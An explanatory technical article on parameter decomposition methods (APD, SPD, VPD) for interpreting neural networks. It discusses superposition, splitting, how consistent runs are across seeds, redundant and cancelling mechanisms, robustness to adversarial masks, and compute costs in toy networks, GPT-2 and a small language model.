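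Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on their network but didn't report results in July 2026. The 64-circuit network used to develop VPD also computes in superposition, but its designers set its weights by hand. Nobody has yet shown that parameter decomposition recovers the right parts from a network that learned to compute in superposition during training.

### Where the interference goes

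The results are convincing for features that a network only stores and reads back. The parts have a clear definition, the methods recover them almost exactly, and the overlapping directions can be derived from them. But the network still produces interference, and deciding when it matters is now part of the decomposition.

In the pentagon network, for example, the output for feature 2 is 0.45 when features 1 and 3 are present. Parts 1 and 3 are important for this input, and so is part 2, because the network uses W a second time, as Wᵀ, to read its hidden layer. If we remove part 2, nothing reads the direction w₂, and the output of 0.45 disappears. Part 2 is therefore causally important for an input that doesn't contain feature 2. We couldn't discover this by looking only at what part 2 reads from the input, because its inner product with the input is zero.

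Strictly speaking, the property that activates this mechanism is "feature 2 is present, or features 1 and 3 are present together". Most people would call the second case an error by the network, but the mechanism-first definition describes what the weights do and doesn't distinguish errors from intended behaviour. If the pair is rare enough, training may give part 2 a low importance when the pair occurs, which slightly reduces accuracy. Whether the second case belongs to the feature then depends on how much error the decomposition allows.

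Larger networks have many small contributions of this kind instead of a single obvious one. Theories of computation in superposition predict that unused mechanisms add noise to the activations, most of which the next nonlinearity filters out. Braun and colleagues therefore expect removing unused parts to change the output by up to roughly the level of this noise. The noise also complicates training the parts to match the original network's hidden activations. The activations shouldn't match everywhere, because removing the unused parts also removes their noise. Braun and colleagues leave open how closely they should match.

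## Whether the number of parts grows with the size of the dictionary

When SPD decomposed the pentagon network, it had 20 subcomponents available and used five. Sparse dictionaries tend to behave differently, because a larger dictionary often splits one latent into several narrower ones. If the subcomponents of a parameter decomposition split in the same way, they would be poor candidates for the steps of a network's algorithm, and the features defined from them would depend on how many subcomponents the researcher made available.

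### One matrix, any number of latents

Braun and colleagues argued in the APD paper that parameter decomposition should avoid splitting. They considered a layer that only multiplies its input by a d × d matrix. The simplest interesting case is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input. Suppose the inputs are vectors of length 1, spread evenly over all directions.

A transcoder with four latents, which read and write the directions right, up, left and down, copies every input exactly. It uses two latents for almost every input. Now suppose we allow only one latent per input, always the strongest, and spread the latents evenly around the circle. We can work out the average squared error for each dictionary size:

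| Latents | Active per input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.003 |

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error to roughly a quarter while the number of active latents stays at one, so a larger dictionary always lowers the training loss. A researcher who inspected the 32 latents would find narrow features, each covering an 11-degree slice of the circle, even though the layer only copies its input. If the next layer's dictionary also had 32 latents, there would be 1,024 connections to describe, although the matrix has only four entries.

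We can try the same with the weights, using 32 rank-one parts that each read one of the 32 directions and write the same direction. These add up to 16 times the identity matrix, so they aren't faithful. Scaling each part by 1/16 corrects the sum, but a single part then supplies only a sixteenth of the output, so the network needs the others as well. Braun and colleagues concluded that APD's losses are lowest when a single d-dimensional component performs the whole map. They argued that adding components couldn't lower the losses because the components would no longer sum to the weights.

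### A remainder defeats the sum

This argument has a gap, because we can add one more part to cancel the surplus. If we keep the 32 parts at full strength and add a remainder equal to −15 times the identity, the 33 parts sum exactly to the identity. If we also label the remainder as unimportant on every input, each input needs only one part, and the error is 0.003. By the minimality criterion, this decomposition is better than the straightforward one, which needs two rank-one parts per input.

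The lookup table described earlier is the extreme case of this trick, with one invented part per training example and a filler part as the remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper that we could invent these parts using only the network's outputs, not its weights, and that they would be useless on new data.

Mechanistic faithfulness, the requirement that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, rules out both decompositions. When the input to the 33-part decomposition points right, one part is important and the other 32, including the remainder, are supposedly unimportant. Removing all 32 does no harm, and keeping them all does no harm because the full set sums to the identity. But if we remove only the remainder, the output is 16 times too long. If we keep the remainder and remove the other 31, the output is 14 times too long and points left. Even with random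 masks, the typical error is about 4.5 times the length of the correct output.

For a linear map, using more parts than necessary only raises the importance penalty. Removing a part uvᵀ changes the output by u times the inner product of v and the input. This change is zero only if the input is perpendicular to v. When inputs point in every direction, almost none are perpendicular to any given v, so every part is important on almost every input. The number of important parts is then the total number of parts, and the smallest number of rank-one parts that can sum to a d-dimensional map is d.

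This reasoning assumes that nothing downstream discards the extra contributions. In the pentagon network, a ReLU discards them, so the matrix W can have five parts although its rank is two. The requirement therefore allows more parts than dimensions only where a nonlinearity discards the extra contributions.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

Because unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, researchers can also combine what they learn from separate inputs. Suppose the network needs a set of parts S₁ for the input x₁ and a set S₂ for x₂. A network built from all the parts in either set should give approximately the right output on both inputs. On x₁, the parts that belong only to S₂ are unimportant, so the output should stay approximately the same whether they are kept or removed. The same holds on x₂ for the parts that belong only to S₁.

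The 32 slices fail this test. One part alone accurately explains an input that points right, and the next part around the circle does the same for an input 11 degrees away. But with both parts switched on, the output for either input is nearly twice as long as it should be.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to start from explanations of single inputs, merge them into explanations of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and continue until they have explained the whole model. They aren't sure that their current decomposition is robust enough for this. An adversary with 20 steps to search for damaging masks causes a KL divergence of 0.83, and one with 320 steps causes 40.2. How much robustness the merging needs is also unclear. They suggest judging this by the ablations that researchers would realistically perform and the data on which they would use the resulting network.

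### An identity matrix in the pentagon network

The SPD paper tested the linear-map argument on a small network. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a version of the pentagon network with an identity matrix I in the middle:

output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The vectors that reach I mostly lie along five directions, one for each feature, so training a transcoder on this step would favor learning five latents. But I has rank two, and two perpendicular parts copy every vector exactly. If we instead split I into five equal parts that each read and write one feature's direction, each part supplies only 40% of the output for its own feature, and the three most useful parts together supply only 92%. We therefore expect five subcomponents for W and two for I.

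SPD found exactly these seven, and its spare subcomponents shrank to nearly zero. In a larger network with 40 features in ten dimensions, it found 40 subcomponents for W and ten for the identity matrix. In both networks, the directions of W's subcomponents matched those of its columns with a score of 1.000. Their lengths were 0.992 and 1.031 times the true lengths in the smaller and larger networks, respectively.

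APD failed on these networks, even though its paper had introduced the argument. The argument is about which decomposition has the lowest loss, and training may not reach that decomposition. SPD could fail too, splitting a matrix of rank 50 into about 100 pieces when the importance penalty was too high. The researchers later found that this splitting largely disappears if masks can't fall below 0. A negative mask subtracts a part instead of ablating it.

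### Four sizes of decomposition

For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with half, twice and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main decomposition. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, so the largest run used only about 4% of what it had. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant. (The figure of about 10,000 given earlier for the main decomposition comes from a different threshold, on average importance.)

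They compared this with transcoders of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Some were per-layer transcoders, which replace one MLP each, and others were cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the outputs of several layers. Nearly all the latents were alive at both sizes in both kinds of transcoder.

Unused capacity doesn't by itself prove that VPD found the right number of parts. Most of the 34 million latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary never became active either, and nobody takes this as evidence that the dictionary found the right number. Perhaps training fails to use VPD's extra subcomponents. This seems less likely than it would for a dictionary, because random masks are almost never exactly 0, so even subcomponents with an importance of 0 keep receiving gradients and can come back into use. The linear-map argument also gives a reason to expect the count to stay flat. However,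 even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, so the sweep doesn't show what happens when capacity is scarce.

The researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes to check that the transcoders were splitting latents and not discovering new ones. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between the directions they write was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, they compared the subcomponents that write each MLP's output, and only 2.7% of those in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. Cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 gave qualitatively similar results.

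This is good evidence that the transcoders split, but weaker evidence that VPD doesn't, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit. If two VPD runs found largely different subcomponents, the percentage would be low for that reason alone.

A stable count could also be too low. In the LessWrong discussion of the VPD paper, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter guesses that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. This is the difficulty described earlier for two such mechanisms. The count also depends on the strength of the frequency penalty, so although it doesn't grow with the dictionary, it isn't a property of the network alone.

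Bushnaq and colleagues say the number of parts stayed similarly flat in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including the toy networks and a two-layer language model trained on simple stories. They published the full comparison only for the 67-million-parameter model, and no other group has repeated it.

### Do different runs find the same parts?

The researchers also ran VPD five times with different random seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, measured by the cosine, and then averaged these best matches. They did the same for transcoders with about 4,000 latents:

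| Method | What is compared | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | Directions written (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD | Directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD | Whole subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| VPD | Subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | Latents | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | Latents | 0.35 |
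| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | Latents | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | Latents | 0.61 |
| VPD before training | Directions written (u) | 0.13 |
| VPD before training | Whole subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.01 |

VPD's agreement across seeds is far above chance and slightly better than that of transcoders also trained on the final output. But transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output, and those agree much better across seeds. VPD's matches are also poor in absolute terms. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and the similarity of two rank-one matrices is lower still, because it is the product of the cosines for their read and write directions. Many subcomponents may therefore fall below the 0.5 cut-off used in the splitting test, which makes the 2.7% harder to interpret.

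Runs can disagree harmlessly when they split the same mechanism in different ways. One run could split the two-dimensional identity matrix into a horizontal and a vertical part, and another could split it along the two diagonals. The directions would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 and the rank-one parts 0.5, yet both pairs add up to the same matrix. If this were the main cause of the disagreement, grouping the subcomponents into components should largely remove it, but grouping raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping, which the researchers did not tune carefully, may have been poor, or the runs may have found different mechanisms. The average similarity could be the same whether every part matched moderately well or half the parts matched closely and the rest not at all.

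Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They note that networks may learn easily because many different settings of the weights work well, and they think there could be many equally good decompositions. They value mechanistic faithfulness more than agreement between seeds. That priority is reasonable for predicting the effects of ablations, but it is awkward for defining features, because the features could then vary from run to run. The published comparison covers only the weights, so it doesn't settle whether they do. Two runs could produce parts that point in different directions but are needed on the same inputs, and the definition of a feature depends on those inputs.

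## Redundant, cancelling and interfering mechanisms

Even if two runs found identical parts, they could differ in which parts they mark as necessary for each input. An ablation tests whether a part matters while certain other parts are present, and the result can change if those other parts change. Two small examples show this, each with parts A and B whose masks, m_A and m_B, are between 0 and 1. In the redundant example, either part is enough on its own, and the output is min(1, m_A + m_B). In the cancelling example, the parts push the output in opposite directions, and the output is 3 + m_A − m_B.

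| Example | Both present | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Removing one part at a time suggests that neither redundant part matters and that both cancelling parts do. Removing both parts of a pair together suggests the reverse. SPD and VPD are stricter than either test because they require the output to be preserved under every permitted combination of masks. We can work out from their published losses how they would label A and B.

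### When either part is enough

A part's importance g is the lowest value its mask can take. In the redundant example, the output therefore stays at 1 for every permitted combination only if g_A + g_B is at least 1. Many pairs of importances satisfy this, and the importance penalty, g_Aᵖ + g_Bᵖ, has to choose among them:

| p | Penalty if one part has importance 1 and the other 0 | Penalty if both have importance 0.5 |
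|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 |

With p above 1, the penalty is lowest when the parts share the importance equally. With p below 1, it is lowest when one part has all the importance, and the penalty is the same whichever part that is. At p = 1, every pair of importances that adds up to 1 has the same penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues' definition of SPD allows p to be above or below 1. In VPD, p falls linearly from 2 to 0.4 over 400,000 training steps, so it passes 1 at step 250,000. In theory, two redundant parts would share the importance until then, after which any tiny imbalance would grow until one part had all of it. Nothing in the example favours either part, so a different random seed could leave the other part with all the importance.

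In the redundant example, we can remove A from the intact network without affecting the output, even if A's importance is 1. A is needed only if B may be missing too. So an importance of 1 doesn't always mean that we can't ablate the subcomponent without affecting the output, as Bushnaq and colleagues describe it. The importances identify a set of parts that is enough to preserve the output, but removing that set may not be enough to destroy it.

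The difference matters for editing. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology by masking the parts that are important only in biological contexts. This edit would leave in place any backup mechanism that held some of the same knowledge but had an importance of 0.

VPD's frequency penalty introduces another arbitrary choice, which is how to divide tokens between two redundant parts. Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens on which either part, A or B, is enough. If A is important on all of them, the frequency penalty, before dividing by the number of tokens, is 1,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 9,967. If A is important on 500 and B on the other 500, it is 1,000 × log₂(501) ≈ 8,969, which is 10% lower. The ordinary importance penalty is 1,000 either way, so the total loss is lower when the parts share the tokens, and every equal division gives the same loss.

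If the parts also have separate work, the frequency penalty is lower when the rarer part handles the shared tokens. Suppose only A works on 900 tokens, only B works on 100, and either works on another 100. The penalty is about 10,633 if A handles the shared tokens and 10,364 if B does.

### Why redundant parts are easy to miss

Random masks are a weak test of redundancy. If A and B both had an importance of 0, their random masks would still add up to at least 1 half the time, and the average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With four parts that are each sufficient, the masks would add up to at least 1 in 23 draws out of 24, and the average error would be only 1/360, or about 0.0028. Giving one part an importance of 1 added slightly more than that, 0.003, to the loss in the earlier three-arrow example, so with the same setting SPD could label all four parts unimportant. VPD's search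 for damaging masks would set all four masks to 0 and find an error of 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of their language model without the adversarial loss but with otherwise identical settings. The adversarial loss improved the results most when the sources were low and the supposedly unimportant parts were almost entirely removed. Hidden redundancy would produce this pattern, because random masks hardly ever remove many parts at once. The pattern could also arise if these parts contribute something the network needs without duplicating one another.

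APD's gradients would also miss redundancy, much as they miss a component that produces a probability of 0.99995. With both parts present, m_A + m_B is 2, well above the level at which the output stops rising, so the gradient is 0.

Redundancy in a network is different from duplication in a decomposition, where training has created two components for one mechanism. Lee Sharkey explained to Filan how APD should remove such duplicates. If two components respond to the same feature, one will almost always have a slightly higher attribution. If only that one is selected as active, training updates it alone, which further raises its attribution on similar inputs. If the network itself has two working mechanisms, however, the components must still sum to weights that contain both. This process could then determine which mechanism counts as active, but it couldn't remove the other from the network.

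### Telling a mechanism from its backup

Suppose B works only to the extent that A is missing, so that the output is m_A + (1 − m_A) × m_B. In the intact network, A does everything and B contributes nothing, so most people would call A the mechanism and B its backup. But the formula expands to m_A + m_B − m_A × m_B, which stays the same if we swap A and B. Ablations that measure only the output therefore can't show which is the backup. If the method labels B important and A unimportant, the decomposition passes every test, because B takes over whenever A is gone.

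The two parts can't share the importance here, because if each has an importance of 0.5, both masks can be 0.5 and the output falls to 0.75. One part must have an importance of 1 whatever the value of p, and the losses don't determine which.

The network's hidden activations could distinguish A from B, since removing A changes them and removing B doesn't. VPD normally trains only on the final output, because matching the hidden activations perfectly would mean reproducing irrelevant noise. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss on hidden activations, the error in those activations fell from 0.41 to 0.33. They regard these errors as similar, so ordinary VPD may already favour the computation that actually takes place. But the errors are averages over all activations and can't show whether it does so for any particular backup.

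### What feature does a backup have?

The mechanism-first definition ties features to the inputs on which the network needs a mechanism, so these arbitrary choices carry over to the features. Suppose a network can recognise French either from accented letters, using part A, or from common short words, using part B. On texts with both, B may have an importance of 0. The feature for B would then be "French text with common short words and no accents", although B responds to the short words wherever they occur.

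If every French text in the sample had both, B might have no feature, because its importance would be 0 on every input. Counting live subcomponents would then leave B out as spare capacity. The frequency penalty could instead divide the French texts between A and B. A researcher might then describe two features, perhaps French news and French fiction, even though A and B each work on both kinds of text.

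Subcomponent activation, the more local measure of activity, partly solves this problem because it would still show B responding to short words on texts where B's importance is 0. But it also shows many responses that are only interference from superposition, so researchers would need another way to tell a working backup from noise.

### Two detectors for "it is"

Bushnaq and colleagues found an overlap in the second of their language model's four attention layers. One query subcomponent there responds to copula verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", which link a subject to a description, but it is usually important only when "it", "there", "here" or a related word comes before the verb. After "she" or "they", it responds strongly but is usually unimportant.

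A query subcomponent matters only if some key subcomponent at an earlier token matches it. This one strongly matches two keys. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together with the query, the first key detects phrases such as "it is", and the second detects "there is" and "here are" as well as "it is". Both matches are strongest in the same head and have weaker effects in one other head.

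The two detectors are not exact copies. The "there" key contributes less on phrases with "it", and in "make it probable" it fails to detect an "it" that the other key detects. The "it" key sometimes responds to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. They also seem to pass on slightly different information. The same four value subcomponents are most likely to be important alongside either key, but another accompanies only the "there" key.

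Both keys tend to be important on the "it" in "it is". If they were interchangeable there, the final importance penalty, with p = 0.4, would favour keeping only one. Each therefore probably adds something useful to the attention score, although training may have failed to remove one of them. The features they detect overlap on this phrase, and neither matches a standard grammatical category. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model would have cleaner detectors. They don't know whether this one lacks them because the layer is too early or because the model is too small.

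They also looked for redundancy between attention heads. The two frequently used parts that help the model attend to recent tokens are spread over several heads, which might all be moving the same information to protect against noise. The researchers measured how much the heads' input and output directions overlap, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), where two random heads of this size would score about 0.14. After they adjusted both the scores and the random baseline for how much the activations vary in each direction, the heads' input directions overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their output directions about as much or slightly more. The effects were weak, but they suggest that the heads mostly carry different information.

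Comparing separate and joint ablations is a more direct test for redundancy. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for two MLP subcomponents that help the model predict a closing angle bracket. The probability of the bracket was 0.547 in the intact model, 0.158 without one subcomponent, 0.243 without the other and 0.046 without both. The separate drops, 0.389 and 0.304, add up to more than the original probability, which could look like overlap.

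But probabilities can't fall below zero, so we should compare log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Separately, the ablations lower the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32, a total of 3.19. Together they lower them by 3.22, so the two effects roughly add up. If the subcomponents were redundant, the joint fall would be much larger than 3.19, and if they cancelled, it would be much smaller. The same comparison for the two "it is" detectors would show whether either is enough on its own.

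### When two parts cancel

In the cancelling example, the output can range from 2 + g_A to 4 − g_B. It stays at 3 for every permitted combination only if both importances are 1. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly accept this result, and count two components as important if we can remove them together but not separately.

A looser rule would require only that the chosen parts reproduce the output by themselves. Under that rule we could drop both A and B, because the output is 3 without them. The explanation would be two parts shorter, and it would omit only computation that has no net effect on the output for this input.

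The stricter rule is better if we want to combine explanations. Suppose another input needs A but not B. Combining the parts that the looser rule keeps for each input gives a network with A but not B, which outputs 4 instead of 3 on the original input. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues criticise earlier methods that find subnetworks by learning a mask and using it directly as the ablation. They think these subnetworks are very unlikely to survive damaging masks.

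The result also depends on whether we group parts before or after testing them. If A and B formed one component with a single mask m, the output would be 3 + m − m = 3 for any m, so the component would be unimportant. VPD tests subcomponents before grouping them and counts a group as important if any member is. If A and B were always important on the same tokens, VPD would probably group them and label the group important on this input, even though removing the whole group would not change the output.

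Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing subcomponents separately is stricter than necessary if those subcomponents will end up in the same component. They don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. They suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training, so that the masks apply to each group as a unit.

Sometimes one part suppresses another without exactly cancelling it. Suppose the output is ReLU(m_A − 2m_B), which is 0 in the intact network. It stays at 0 as long as m_A is no more than twice m_B. Since m_A can always be 1, B needs an importance of 0.5, while A can have an importance of 0. The explanation for this input then includes B but not A, even though B is needed only to suppress A.

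### Noise from idle parts

In a network that computes in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. The earlier example of 100 idle subcomponents could describe such a network. Random masks shifted its output by about 0.3, while removing every subcomponent that subtracts from it shifted it by 5.

That example supports searching for damaging masks, but it also shows why the search can be too strict. If we required the output to survive the worst masks, we would have to mark many of the idle parts as important. The description would become much longer and would no longer distinguish the parts that produce the output from the parts that add noise.

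The gap between typical and worst cases also grows with the number of idle parts. If n parts make contributions of equal size, half of them positive, the worst masks shift the output √(3n) times as much as random masks typically do. This ratio is about 17 for 100 parts, and would be about 170 for the language model, which has about 9,800 live subcomponents that are idle on an average token. This is only a rough guide, because real contributions vary in size and don't simply add up.

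VPD's evaluation search limits this problem by sharing one set of masks across a batch of texts. If the signs of the 100 contributions are unrelated from one input to the next, about 25 parts will be negative on both of any two inputs, and removing them shifts both outputs by 2.5 instead of 5. Under the same assumption, a single set of masks that pushes the outputs upwards on 128 inputs shifts each by only about 0.35 on average, little more than random masks do. The search would still reveal a systematic fault in the decomposition, such as an invented part that distorts every text, because the same masks would damage the output on every text.

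Bushnaq and colleagues justify the sharing with the biology example. Someone who edits a model to remove its knowledge of biology is very unlikely to choose masks that happen to match the noise in an unrelated text. If the masks did match, the model would misbehave only on that text. A systematic fault, however, could make such an edit change the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects.

### How much robustness is enough?

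When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks shared across 128 texts of 512 tokens, the KL divergence from the original model grew quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps in the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks applied to random sets of matrices gave a divergence of 0.24. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original. After 160 steps, the masked model was therefore much worse than one that guesses uniformly, because it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. After 20 steps, it could still write text that wasn't entirely nonsensical, which surprised the researchers.

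We can't tell from these figures how much of the damage comes from harmless noise. Sharing the masks across 128 texts greatly reduces the effect of noise when there are 100 idle parts, but less so when there are thousands. In the same simplified calculation with 9,800 idle parts, the shared masks could still shift the outputs about 12 times as much as random masks. Using more texts would help separate noise from a systematic fault, because quadrupling the number of texts should roughly halve a shift caused by noise but leave one caused by a systematic fault about the same.

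Bushnaq and colleagues don't attribute all the damage to noise. They list the lack of robustness as a limitation and suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible. They describe their search method as relatively primitive and suggest directing it towards masks more likely to matter, for example by concentrating on combinations of parts that are important for other texts in the same batch. Researchers would switch on these combinations when they merge explanations of different inputs.

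Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but their practical standard is to consider only realistic ablations. A short description that ignores the idle parts may then be good enough if the harmful combinations are unlikely to occur. They concede that this description isn't completely faithful, because the idle circuits are slightly involved in computing the output, but they think it would still predict the network's behaviour in almost all the cases of interest.

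This standard works well for edits that a person chooses by hand for reasons unrelated to the noise. It is harder to apply when an automated search looks for masks that produce some desired behaviour. Such a search adjusts the masks step by step, much as the adversarial search does, so it could reach combinations that a person would almost never try. Researchers would then need to know how well the decomposition holds up against a search at least as thorough as the one that chose the edit.

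## Cost and accuracy at larger scale

A more thorough search for damaging masks takes more computation, and the need for computation has limited parameter decomposition since it was first applied to toy networks. The largest networks that APD decomposed had about 100,000 weights in their MLPs, while VPD decomposes about 28 million weights. To reach that scale, researchers had to find ways that take less memory and computation to store the parts and to decide which ones an input uses.

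### Why APD couldn't grow

Each APD component is as large as the network it decomposes. Braun and colleagues used 200 components for the toy network with two MLPs, so they needed 20 million numbers to explain 100,000 parameters. Even with only 10,000 components, the same approach would need about 280 billion numbers for VPD's 28 million weights. Braun and colleagues warned that memory could, in the worst case, grow roughly as the square of the number of parameters, which would mean about 800 trillion numbers for VPD's weights.

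To compute its gradients, APD also needs a separate backward pass for each output, a calculation that runs from the output back to the weights. This is manageable for a toy network with 100 outputs, but a language model that chooses among 50,277 tokens would need 50,277 backward passes for every prediction. Braun and colleagues thought a randomised method might reduce this to one pass.

They also had reasons to expect versions that need less compute. Theories of computation in superposition suggest that a network can hold many non-interfering mechanisms only if each has low rank or sits in a few layers, so most of the numbers in a full-size component would be unnecessary. They also suspected that sparse dictionaries would take more work overall than parameter decomposition. Reverse engineering a whole network would require a dictionary for every layer, whose size isn't known in advance, and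 then further work to find the connections between dictionaries.

SPD saves memory by using rank-one subcomponents. A rank-one piece of a matrix with 768 columns and 3,072 rows takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the whole matrix takes 2.4 million. VPD also uses rank-one subcomponents, and its 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers in total, a little over four times as many as the weights they decompose.

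This saving may shrink in larger models, depending on how many subcomponents they need. A matrix ten times as wide and ten times as tall has 100 times as many weights, and each of its subcomponents is ten times as long. If it needs ten times as many subcomponents, their storage also grows by a factor of 100. But if the number of mechanisms grows in proportion to the number of weights, the matrix needs 100 times as many subcomponents, and their storage grows by a factor of 1,000. We can't tell which is more likely from VPD's four runs at different capacities, because they all decomposed the same network.

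SPD was also easier to tune than APD, which had worked poorly beyond two layers. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that their method removed the main barriers to scaling to language models, but later work on language models showed that this was too optimistic.

### Importance in a sequence of tokens

One obstacle is that language models read sequences of tokens, whereas the toy networks have no sequence. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith point out that each of SPD's importance functions takes a single token as input. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", such a function must give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more when the model processes "manager". The problem is worst for an attention layer's value and output matrices, because the layer may attend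 to one occurrence and ignore the other.

The solution is a small single-head attention layer that runs before the importance functions and gives them information about other tokens and about position. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slows training from nine steps per second to six, or to two without an optimised implementation of attention.

The researchers tested this on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each input has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, and a special token S appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first S. For example, if a shorter input were "7, 3, S, 9, 4, S", the answer would be 9.

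Solving this takes two steps. In the first layer, the 9 attends to the token before it and records that it follows an S. In the second layer, the final S uses that record to attend to the 9 and copies its identity. This is an induction head, as described earlier.

SPD recovered the two steps. Of the 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, it used only one for each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. These were important almost exclusively at the tokens where the circuit needs them. The second layer's value matrix used 11, about five of them at a time. The researchers think it needs more because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

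Removing the unimportant subcomponents barely changed the model's output, but it noticeably changed the first layer's attention pattern, with a divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. The researchers trained the model and its decomposition only on the final prediction, which depends on what a single token attends to in the first layer. The change may therefore be in attention that doesn't affect the answer.

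### Two sentences in GPT-2

The same researchers then applied SPD to GPT-2-small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the model decomposed with VPD, but they decomposed it using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* doesn't list the layers it decomposes. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it in the VPD paper as covering a single layer, but one of its losses masks random subsets of the decomposed layers. This suggests that there were several, unless "layer" here means a single weight matrix.

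Two sentences use only a small part of GPT-2, so training a decomposition on them can write new computation into the rest instead of recovering the model's own. For instance, a few subcomponents in the last layer could learn to output "golf" directly, and all other subcomponents could then have an importance of 0. The loss that masks random subsets of layers is meant to prevent this. The new subcomponents have no effect when the subset leaves out the last layer, and they may conflict with the original weights in the other layers when the subset includes it. VPD's random choice of matrices to mask works in a similar way.

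The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only for Kobe Bryant's name, one for each half of it, and another was active only for "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original GPT-2 greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated sentences. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods, so the edit had weakened the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse link.

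The researchers describe 96 subcomponents as a 99% reduction in size, but this count leaves out some of the computation. If every query or key subcomponent in an attention layer is off, the layer still attends equally to all the tokens it can see. They also used an importance function that looks at one token at a time, not their new one with attention. They did not report the loss on ordinary text or a search for damaging masks. The experiment therefore showed that SPD could find a few narrow facts in a real language model, but not that it could explain how the model works.

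### A whole language model

VPD was the first of these methods to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model at once. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it the same number of subcomponents in each of the four layers, but the layers used them very unevenly:

| Layer | Subcomponents available | Used somewhere in the data | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
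| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average of 205 subcomponents per token is about 8.5 for each of the 24 matrices, whose ranks can be as high as 768. Each subcomponent has at most 3,840 numbers, so 205 of them have at most 790,000, less than 3% of the number of weights in those matrices.

The published training details don't include the hardware or running time, but the settings allow a rough estimate of the computation. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on 64 texts of 512 tokens per step, or 13.1 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52.4 billion used to train the language model. But VPD does much more work per token. It runs the original model once and masked versions of it four times, once with random masks and three times with adversarial ones. Each masked version multiplies by all the subcomponents,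 which contain four times as many numbers as the original matrices. VPD also trains its large importance predictor. Counting multiplications suggests that the decomposition took roughly five times as much computation as training the model, although this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

The memory bottleneck is different from APD's. The subcomponents now take up the least memory, at 121 million numbers, compared with about 540 million for the importance predictor and about 1.3 billion for the persistent adversary's sources. The adversary's memory use could become a problem in larger models, because the number of sources grows with the number of subcomponents. A million subcomponents would require 33 billion sources at the same batch size.

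### What the short description loses

If the decomposition were perfect, the model would predict text equally well under any permitted masks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its loss on held-out text under several kinds of masking, leaving out the Δ-components in each case:

| Treatment of the subcomponents | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
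| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Kept whole if importance is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Kept whole if importance is above 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Kept whole if importance is above 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

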